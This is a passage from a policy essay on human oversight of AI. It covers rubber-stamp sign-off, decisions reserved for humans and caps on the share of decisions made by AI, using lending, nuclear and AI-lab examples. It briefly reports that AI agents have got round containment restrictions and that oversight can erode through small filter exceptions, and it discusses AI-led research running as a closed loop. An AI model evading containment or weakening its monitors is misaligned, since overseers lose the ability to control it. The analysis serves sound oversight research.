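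Expertise does not reliably protect a reviewer either. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six readers is a small sample, but the result suggests that hiring better reviewers may not solve the problem. In another experiment, manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this but the agents mostly denied it, so a bank would learn little by asking its officers whether they think for themselves.

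### Whether approval improves decisions

Even an attentive reviewer can make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but it did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. This shortfall was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, and worsened them when the AI was better.

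A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, q the share of wrong recommendations that the officer corrects, and f the share of right recommendations that she mistakenly overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

e × q > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the lender's software gives 5,000 wrong recommendations in the 100,000 borderline cases, and the officers correct half of them. If they also overturn 4% of the 95,000 right ones, they remove 2,500 errors and add 3,800, so the total rises from 5,000 to 6,300. To reduce the total, they would have to overturn fewer than about 2.6% of the right recommendations.

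Besides accuracy, sign-off can preserve people's influence over institutions. Someone who cares about this might accept 1,300 extra mistakes to have officers who understand the bank's lending and can object to it. But officers who approve without understanding don't provide that benefit either.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight assigned to them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers shift blame onto front-line staff. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review its case.

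Green based his argument on existing policies and earlier research, some of it on software much simpler than today's, and did not run a new experiment. His proposal still seems sensible, because it makes the organisation prove that its reviewers are effective, so applicants don't have to prove that a reviewer was ineffective.

### What courts accept as real review

Some judges have already asked organisations for this kind of proof. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on lawsuits that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply because members of a specialist team had looked at the cases, and a lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

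The appeal court treated Uber's closures of drivers' accounts as solely automated decisions, despite Uber's argument that humans reviewed them. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the court considered their involvement little more than a symbolic act. In the Ola case, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions to fraud scores and earnings profiles, which could affect the work that drivers received.

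The judgments are consistent with earlier guidance from EU data protection regulators, who warned companies not to use token human review to avoid Article 22. Under that guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

None of this sets a minimum review time. If the example lender's officers spent two minutes on each of the 900,000 files they currently never see, a court deciding whether that was enough would probably ask what they had looked at, what they knew about lending and whether they could change the result. Two minutes might be enough to notice that an applicant had entered her yearly income as a monthly figure, and a lender with records of such corrections would have a fair case. If the officers had changed only 11 of the 900,000 results, the lender would struggle to show that the review was more than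 symbolic, though it could reply that its software was very accurate.

### Making sign-off real

Supporters of sign-off rules can answer that these failures come from bad implementation. The rules can set a minimum review time, give reviewers information from outside the system and real authority to refuse, and require tests of the reviewers. Each of these measures helps but has drawbacks.

A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write. If the lender had to spend ten minutes on every application, it would need about 104 officers instead of 40. Customers would wait longer, and AI systems would be idle for longer. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report that Claude's sessions at Anthropic are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. The rule would stop Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, especially if it also banned approval in batches. But an officer can leave a file open for ten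 minutes while doing something else, and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment worked for about an hour and still followed their agents.

A different weakness arises when the approver sees only the system's own record. Li and colleagues prove that if two cases leave identical records but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only those records must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, but information from outside the system can. For example, two applicants may submit payslips that look equally genuine, although one is forged. An officer who sees only the software's file cannot tell them apart, but calling the employers could reveal the forgery.

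Li and colleagues describe a case in which the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Nobody could have found the error by reading the report alone, and it came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

Making a ten-minute call in each of the example lender's 100,000 borderline cases would take about 16,700 hours, roughly a quarter of its officers' time. The requirement fails if the rule accepts the system's own data as confirmation, as California's SB 947 does, or if the employer's answer comes from software that reads the same forged payslip.

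Authority to refuse means that an officer can reject a recommendation without being penalized for it. This requires skilled and fairly senior staff, and some of their refusals will be mistakes. A bank can undermine this authority by rewarding speed or by requiring a written explanation only when an officer disagrees with the software. It could instead require an explanation for every decision, but officers might then copy the software's reasons, much as the analysts repeated their agents' arguments.

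Another way to protect an officer's judgement is to have her decide before she sees the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before making their own. The bank would lose much of the time that the software saves, because the officer would have to work through the file herself. Deciding first also does not guarantee that she will keep to her own judgement, since analysts who had already stated a view gave it up in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

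Seeded-error tests can show whether the other measures are working. The organisation plants known mistakes among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for AI companies and point to precedents in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not, and face sanctions if they don't take part.

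The example lender could plant 100 flawed recommendations a year among each officer's borderline cases. At 38 minutes a file, reviewing the 4,000 planted files would take about 2,500 hours, or 4% of the officers' time. The results would be fairly rough for individual officers. An officer who caught 70 of her 100 errors might have a true catch rate between about 60% and 78%. The lender would also need to count how often officers reject sound recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

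As Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because whoever plants them can include only mistakes they have thought of. And if the bank designs and marks its own test, it has a reason to make the errors obvious. A regulator could supply the files instead, but it would have to know the bank's lending well enough to make them convincing.

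The catch rate matters even more when a person signs off stages of a long task by an AI agent. In the model that Li and colleagues use, each step is right with a probability of at least p, provided the earlier steps were right. A run of L steps is then entirely right with a probability of at least p^L. If a designer wants that figure to be no lower than some target τ, the longest permissible gap between checks is

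L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, a check must come at least every 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error 99% of the time, the probability that any of the eight leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If it corrects only half of them, the same formula gives a limit of 89%. An organisation that does not know its reviewers' catch rate cannot tell which of these figures is closer to its own. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

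## Reserving some decisions for humans

A reserved decision is a kind of decision that only humans may make, however capable the AI is. A sign-off rule lets software work out an answer for a person to approve, usually so that the person can catch the software's mistakes, whereas a reservation keeps AI out of the role altogether. Similarly, US presidents must be at least 35, so a 30-year-old is ineligible even if she can prove she has excellent judgement.

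Better software weakens the case for only one of the two rules. If the example lender makes officers approve loans because its software gets 5% of them wrong, the case for that rule weakens as the error rate falls. A lower error rate doesn't affect the case for reserving the decision to repossess a home if the lender's reason is that a person should answer for making someone homeless. Reserving a decision for humans therefore needs a justification other than accuracy, and supporters have to accept that people may sometimes decide worse than the software would have.

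### Nuclear weapons

The best-known decision reserved for humans is whether to use nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this the first such statement by the two countries. The statement did not define "human control" or include any means of checking compliance.

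The related US statute, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, became law the following month as part of the annual defence act. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Read closely, that phrase covers the steps between a president's order and a launch, on the assumption that the president gives the order. The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

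Congress is considering a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom. As of 17 November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran.

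On 19 November 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump reached a wider understanding in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described it in two ways in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second limit is much narrower, since most military decisions are minor. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who only watches a screen is involved.

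The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

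In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes that neither country has much incentive to hold back alone. The nuclear promise partly avoids this problem because most leaders want to keep the launch decision anyway. The exception is a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation, to allow a retaliatory launch after its leaders were dead.

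### Discretion in German public offices

Section 35a, added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit) entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority usually has discretion where a statute provides that it "may" do something. It has a margin of assessment where it has some freedom in applying a vague term, as when it judges whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

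The test depends on the law that governs the decision, not on how good the software is. If a statute obliges an office to grant a permit to anyone who meets four conditions, the legislature can let software issue it. If the office may waive a fine in cases of hardship, an official has to be involved, even if software would judge hardship more consistently. An inspector can mostly apply the test by reading the statute, without examining the software.

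Section 35a has two weaknesses. It prohibits only full automation, so an official can satisfy it by confirming the software's proposal, in which case it protects people little more than a sign-off rule would. It is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature can override it with a more specific one. The legislature can instead avoid Section 35a by replacing "may" with "must" and a list of conditions in the law that governs a decision, which removes the official's judgement. No official could then make an exception for someone whose hardship does not fit the list.

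Under a separate rule, software can issue tax assessments unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated field of the tax return, so those who know about the field can choose a human decision.

### Health insurers, therapists and lawyers

Lawmakers can also reserve a decision for people with a professional licence, since the law already identifies who holds one. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in force since 1 January 2025, governs how health insurers use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual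 circumstances.

The law reserves for humans only decisions that go against the patient, so insurers can still use software to approve care quickly. The word "delay" closes a loophole that would let software leave a request unanswered instead of refusing it. The list of things the reviewer must consider also matters, because the Cigna doctors who refused claims in 1.2 seconds were licensed physicians, and a rule about who decides would not have stopped them. However, SB 1120 does not set a minimum time for the review.

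Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves some therapy tasks for humans and requires human sign-off on others. A licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. These bans would apply even to an AI system that read emotions better than any therapist. The law also prohibits AI from producing treatment plans "without review and approval" by the therapist. Therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and billing. Companies may not offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

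The prohibition on therapeutic communication is fairly easy to check, since a chat log would show a breach. What counts as therapy is less clear. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials, and a person who talks about her grief to a general-purpose chatbot may be doing something close to all three. People who cannot afford a therapist or find one nearby may lose the chatbot's help without gaining a human therapist.

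In 2026, the same week he signed SB 947, California Governor Newsom also signed a law that bans lawyers from handing over core work wholly to AI, as Kobie reported in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). Under a limit with that wording, a lawyer who has AI draft a contract and then rewrites one clause has not handed over the work "wholly". The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR has the same weakness. "Core" is also unclear, because lawyers already disagree about whether legal research is a central part of their job or preparation for it.

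### Go/no-go decisions at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies list the decisions they will never leave to AI agents. The list would cover approvals that, if wrong, would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. Candidates include starting a costly training run, deploying a model inside the company or releasing it, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and pausing development on safety grounds. A company would also test whether the people who make these decisions catch deliberately planted errors. It would report the results and describe any case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

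The proposal would require companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for humans. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would write the reporting standard, and independent examiners would check the reports. A company could comply by submitting an empty list, but that would be awkward to defend once published. Employees and legislators could also hold a company to whatever its published list included.

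Companies have so far committed to little about which decisions they will reserve for humans. Pistillo and colleagues report that people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the major go/no-go decisions, but that it is unclear which of these the companies would keep in human hands however capable agents become. In a filing of 2 November 2026 for its planned share listing, Anthropic wrote that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not specify which. Even that would only require people to sign off on decisions. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little except the overall direction.

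Some of the candidate decisions would be much easier to reserve than others. A large training run has a clear start and uses a great deal of computing power, so a company can require a credential that only a few executives hold. A decision to weaken oversight is harder to reserve, because oversight can weaken through dozens of small changes, such as a new exception in a filter, none of which looks like a major decision. Technical barriers also have gaps. Pistillo and colleagues note that the classifiers companies use to block risky actions stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that agents with strong hacking skills have already got round restrictions meant to contain them.

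### Which decisions can be reserved

Reserving a decision for humans works best when the decision is rare, happens at an identifiable moment and belongs to a known office-holder, as with a nuclear launch. Rarity gives the office-holder time to think, and the other two features let an inspector find out whether the right person acted. The decisions that Section 35a and SB 1120 reserve aren't rare, but each one produces a document that the recipient can usually challenge. Those rules can be enforced against an organisation that removes its people entirely, although they don't guarantee that anyone gives a case much thought.

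The table applies the three features to other decisions. The figures for repossessions and military targets are assumptions.

| Decision | Frequency | Identifiable moment | Office-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rates | Eight scheduled meetings a year | A recorded vote | The 12 voting members of the Federal Reserve's committee |
| Home repossessions by the example lender | 400 a year | The instruction to start proceedings | A senior officer |
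| Loan applications at the example lender | 1,000,000 a year | The offer or refusal | Any of 40 officers |
| Targets in a large air campaign | 300 a day | Several, from listing a target to firing | Commanders at different levels |

Interest rate decisions would be easy to reserve for humans, because they are made in a few public votes by named people. Loans would be much harder. If a country applied the German test to banks, it would reserve almost every loan decision, since applicants generally have no right to a loan and the bank has discretion. The 40 officers would again have 3.84 minutes per application. Copying SB 1120 and reserving only refusals would be more practical. Officers would then handle the 200,000 applications that the software now refuses on its own and the 100,000 borderline ones, with about 13 minutes for each. But the bank would save time whenever it approved someone,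 so it might start approving people who could not repay.

Repossessions are a better choice to reserve for humans. If officers spent ten hours on each of the 400 cases, enough to visit the family and look for an alternative, the work would take 4,000 hours, about 6% of their time. A lender that delegates a million loan decisions and reserves 400 repossessions still keeps people in charge of the decisions that do the most harm to individual customers.

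Targeting decisions are hard to reserve for humans, partly because there can be so many of them. A commander who approved 300 targets in a ten-hour day would have two minutes for each. It is also unclear which act to reserve, because one officer may list a target, another may match it to a weapon and a third may release the weapon. There may also be too little time for a human to decide, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. A government could reserve the decision to start a campaign, which is close to Bessent's "major military actions", but it could still delegate every targeting decision within that campaign. Negotiators on autonomous weapons often turn to broader phrases such as "meaningful human control".

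### When AI shapes everything before the decision

The most serious objection to reserving decisions for humans is that a person can take the final action while AI shapes everything that leads up to it. Nuclear early warning is the clearest example. Section 1638, which protects human action in a launch, also endorses using AI to strengthen early-warning networks. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents this combination as its strength because people keep the final authorisation.

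Suppose that software combines satellite and radar data, estimates the probability of an attack and drafts options for a response. The president has a few minutes and no other source of information. If the software reports an attack with 98% confidence, she may order a launch that she would never have ordered otherwise, and still comply fully with the 2024 statement. Pistillo and colleagues make the same point about companies. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over decisions), which tends to go to whoever has the information.

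One reply is that it still matters whether a human takes the final step. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. If the system had been able to launch missiles by itself, nobody would have had the chance to doubt the warning. But Petrov had evidence from outside the system, like a loan officer who calls an employer about a payslip.

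Some invented figures show how much a second source can add. Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack in any year, that the satellites always detect one, and that they raise a false alarm once a century. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%.

If a separate radar network always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 false alarms, the probability that an attack is real after both warnings rises to about 99%. The gain depends on the two sources making unrelated mistakes. If a single AI system processes both sets of data before anyone sees them, one fault could produce both warnings. A rule reserving a decision for an office-holder could therefore require that they receive some evidence the AI has not processed. This would work for radar readings, which an expert can interpret directly. It would be harder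 to do when a company executive is deciding whether to release a model, because AI agents may have run every test on it.

AI may differ from human advisers, which would weaken another reply, that leaders have always depended on advisers. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that some soldiers and civil servants resist abuses because they have varied values and their own duty to obey the law, whereas AI systems could be built to obey without exception. The same system could also do the work of a whole bureaucracy. Fifty copies of one model may all make the same mistake, while a president with fifty human advisers will probably hear from one who disagrees.

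LawAI proposes reserving the earlier stages as well. Congress would prohibit AI by default in designated areas of government, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions. To use AI in one of these areas, the president would have to submit a detailed proposal for a particular system and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Narrow AI systems would be exempt, and testing would not need approval. Officials who wilfully broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties. This is weaker than a true reservation because Congress can lift it, but it covers the software that chooses suspects as well as the prosecutor's decision to charge them. LawAI concedes that a gridlocked Congress might handle such approvals badly.

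Senator Kirsten Gillibrand took a similar approach in a June 2026 bill that would ban AI from nuclear targeting, Liang reports. The Senate committee left that ban out of its draft. Reserving the earlier stages for humans has a drawback, because people also make mistakes when they interpret sensor data, and AI that reduced false alarms would make an accidental war less likely. A ban on AI in early warning might protect human control but increase the risk of accidental war, which human control is supposed to reduce.

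The remaining option is to let AI prepare the decision and use seeded-error tests to check that the office-holder can still reject its advice. Rare decisions are easy to reserve, but they provide few chances to test the person making them. If a company planted five flawed proposals a year and its chief executive rejected four, her true rate of rejection could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The company could run more tests as exercises, but she would know they were exercises.

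## Capping the share of decisions made by AI

A cap on automated share would limit the fraction of decisions or work done by AI, whereas reserving a few decisions for humans leaves an organisation free to automate everything else. For example, a country might forbid banks to leave more than half of their lending decisions to software. The cap is a single number, like a compute limit, and each bank can choose which decisions to keep in human hands. But a bank's measured share depends on how people count decisions.

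### What a cap has to specify

A cap needs a unit, a denominator, weights and a period.

The share depends on what counts as one decision. The example lender verifies an applicant's income, estimates her risk of default and sets an interest rate, so it could report one decision or three. Counting one decision per person affected removes most of this freedom. Research and administration often have no applicant, so the natural unit there is a task, which is harder to define.

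A cap on AI's share of decisions needs a denominator, the total that the share is measured against. The lender's software decides 90% of loan applications but a smaller share of all decisions made at the bank, which include those about staff holidays and office furniture. A cap on the number of AI decisions would need no denominator, but it would have to be set separately for each bank and would penalise any bank that gained customers.

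Weights settle how much each decision counts. With equal weights, a $500 loan matters as much as a mortgage.

The period is the time over which the regulator averages the share of decisions made by AI. Under an annual cap of 50%, the lender could automate 80% of its decisions from January to June and 20% from July to December. A daily cap would force the lender to stop the software whenever several officers were ill. A quarterly average might be a reasonable compromise, provided the regulator looks at the whole quarter. If it samples a single week that the lender knows about in advance, the lender can prepare for that week.

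### How the example lender could get under the cap

Suppose the lender faces an annual cap of 50%, counted by number of decisions. To comply honestly, its officers would have to decide 500,000 applications instead of 100,000, and their time for each would fall from 38 minutes to under eight. Keeping the 38 minutes would take about 158 more officers. The lender could also keep its 40 officers, let the software decide only 100,000 applications, and turn away the other 800,000 applicants.

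There is a much cheaper way. After the software has decided an application, an officer could choose which standard letter to send. If officers did this 800,000 times and the bank logged each choice as a human decision, the AI's share would be

900,000 / (1,000,000 + 800,000) = 50%.

At three seconds a letter, this would take about 670 hours, or 1% of the officers' time, and no applicant would get a different answer.

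Weighting decisions by the value of the loan would defeat this trick, because choosing a letter involves no lending. Suppose 50,000 of the applications are for mortgages averaging $200,000 and the other 950,000 are for loans averaging $5,000. Together they are worth $14.75 billion. If officers now decide a tenth of each kind, the software's share is 90% by value as well as by number. The table shows the results of three ways the lender could try to comply.

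| What the lender does | AI share by number | AI share by value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Logs 800,000 choices of letter as human decisions | 50% | 90% |
| Counts a $50 million loan to another bank, which its treasurer renews on 250 nights a year | 90% | 49% |
| Has officers decide 36,875 mortgages and nothing else | 96% | 50% |

In the third row, the treasurer does the same work as before, but renewing one loan 250 times adds $12.5 billion to the human side. In the last row, the bank complies with a cap on AI by giving the software more applicants than it had originally. At 38 minutes a mortgage, the work would need only 15 officers, so the bank could dismiss the other 25. A regulator might still accept this outcome because people would decide many of the loans with the most at stake, although no officer would handle a request for $5,000.

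The regulator can prevent the tricks in the second and third rows by using a denominator that the bank doesn't control. If the rule divides the number of applications that software decided by the number that customers submitted, extra clicks and overnight loans don't affect the result. Rubber-stamped approvals would still count as human decisions.

The total number of decisions can also change when nobody is trying to evade the cap. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader objects that the "fraction of work done by AIs" doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. For example, cheap software might let the lender start offering instant credit of $50. If the AI decided nine million such requests a year, its share of all decisions would rise from 90% to 99%, although the officers would still decide the same cases.

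### Automation levels in AI research

The most developed measurements of the share of work that is automated come from AI research, where many people want to know how close AI is to developing its own successors. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic labels these levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column of the table applies the levels to lending.

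| Level | Role of the AI | At the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An officer reads the file and decides |
| AL1 | Marginal, such as looking things up | She asks a chatbot what a term means |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a human does most of it and reviews everything | Software summarises the bank statements |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close human direction | Software drafts sections of the assessment as she requests them, and she makes the judgements |
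| AL4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | Software proposes a refusal and she approves it |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Software refuses and nobody looks |

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy whose finest level has 378 categories. Its AI model, Claude, studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated it on the scale. Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D (AL4) as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Pistillo and colleagues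 still cited the August figure in November.

The lender's 900,000 automatic decisions would all be at AL5, so on this scale an ordinary bank can be far more automated than a leading AI company. Levels rise as people become less involved, and a simple credit score can replace people entirely in a routine decision.

The 26% also depends on how Anthropic counted. If the 378 categories had equal weight, 26% would be about 98 of them, but weighting them by staff hours or computing power could give a very different figure. Claude's share of code is much higher. Anthropic reported in November that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged. But that share is a poor guide to how much AI contributes. One guess, from a post on the Redwood Research blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate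 code of little value.

The ratings are the weakest part of the index. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on whether a person directs the AI closely or only supervises it. About 64% of the work is at AL3, so wrongly rating a tenth of it one level higher would add about six points to the headline figure.

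Outside checks are possible, but the public may learn little from them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually well-informed check by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. This would matter less under a legal cap, because a regulator could see an AI company's confidential records without publishing them, as bank supervisors routinely do with banks' records.

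### Other measures

OpenAI measures AI use by effort. As of November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, or 85% of the total (5.7 out of 6.7), according to Pistillo and colleagues. It would be hard to base a cap on this share because it barely changes once agents do most of the work. If the ratio rose from 50 to 100, the share would only rise from 98% to 99%. Counting workdays also doesn't measure whether the agents decided anything.

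Pistillo and colleagues think that such ratios are already inflated. They cite a project in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. The agents generated text that would take one person thousands of years to read. One project of that size could dominate a company's figures for the month.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and warn that no single one tracks automation perfectly. Some metrics could come from ordinary company records, including the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, and the capital share of R&D spending (the part that pays for equipment and computing instead of people). Others concern decisions more directly, including how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and which actions AI systems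 have permission to take.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose the example lender's officers cost $3.2 million a year and its software costs $800,000. The capital share would be 20%, although the software makes 90% of the decisions. Accountants can verify the capital share much more easily than the share of decisions, but it would fall if the software became cheaper, even if the software decided more cases.

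A list of permissions may be the most useful of these for capping AI's share of decisions, because it records in advance what software is allowed to do. An inspector would still need the logs to learn how many decisions each permission covers.

Any average also fails to show how AI-led tasks are distributed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may stay slightly involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. That line could then run as a closed loop, in which AI agents improve AI systems without anyone directing them. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The average is 26% whether AI leads two or three tasks in every project, or all the tasks in two projects and six in a third.

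One proposal is to report AI's level of involvement in each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads everything. A cap could also apply to each line separately. If a lender had to stay under 50% in each of student loans, car loans and mortgages, it could not offset fully automated student loans with carefully reviewed mortgages. This would create more boundaries to argue about, since a loan to a student buying a car could count as either a student loan or a car loan.

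### Whether pacing would turn a measurement into a limit

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development, which people in the industry call "pacing". In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated on pacing. These figures could show whether a slowdown was happening, but would not oblige anyone to slow down.

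Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the metrics they propose and that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. They add that policymakers may later have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI R&D. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a California state agency recommended in November that the state require companies to report automation levels. These steps would help measure automation, but to cap it, a regulator would still have to choose a maximum, appoint someone to check compliance and decide what happens to a company that exceeds it.

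Capping the automated share is also an indirect way to limit the pace of development. If every company held its AL4 share at 26% while its agents became twice as fast, development could still speed up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, refers to the acceleration itself, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company has said it may soon meet that definition. But it is harder to attribute a speedup to AI than to attribute work to it, because researchers would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Every company would also have an interest in the result.

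An agreement could use a share as a tripwire instead of a cap. For example, a company whose AL4 share passed 50% might have to admit outside inspectors or publish the list of decisions it reserves for humans. Crossing a tripwire has milder consequences than breaching a cap, so companies would have less reason to cheat, though they would still have some. An AI company could move tasks from AL4 back to AL3 by having a researcher approve each step of work that she previously approved once at the end. Anthropic's 26% figure may be fairly accurate partly because nothing depends on it yet.

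The checks would also have to be frequent. Anthropic's share went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a company that reported once a year could far exceed a threshold before anyone outside knew. A legal cap in the United States looks unlikely for now. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that President Trump had rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

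### Counting who can settle an outcome

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, propose tracking decisive coalitions instead of counting decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever everybody else wants. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Their model, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide things together. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

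Suppose a committee of five at the example lender decides by majority vote what score an applicant needs for automatic approval. Any three members can set the score, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. The table shows who is in them as AI systems replace human members.

| AI members | Groups of three humans | Mixed groups | Groups of three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
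| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a five-member body that decides by majority vote, two AI members need the support of at least one human, while the three humans can decide alone if they agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can decide alone if they agree, and the humans need at least one AI vote. Each replacement of a human with an AI system raises the AI share of seats by 20 percentage points, but only the third gives AI systems a majority.

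Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The wording would matter, because a rule that every decisive coalition must include a human can allow a different number of AI members than a rule that the humans must be able to decide alone. In a committee of five that decides by majority, each rule allows at most two AI members. If the committee needed four votes, the first rule would allow up to three and the second only one.

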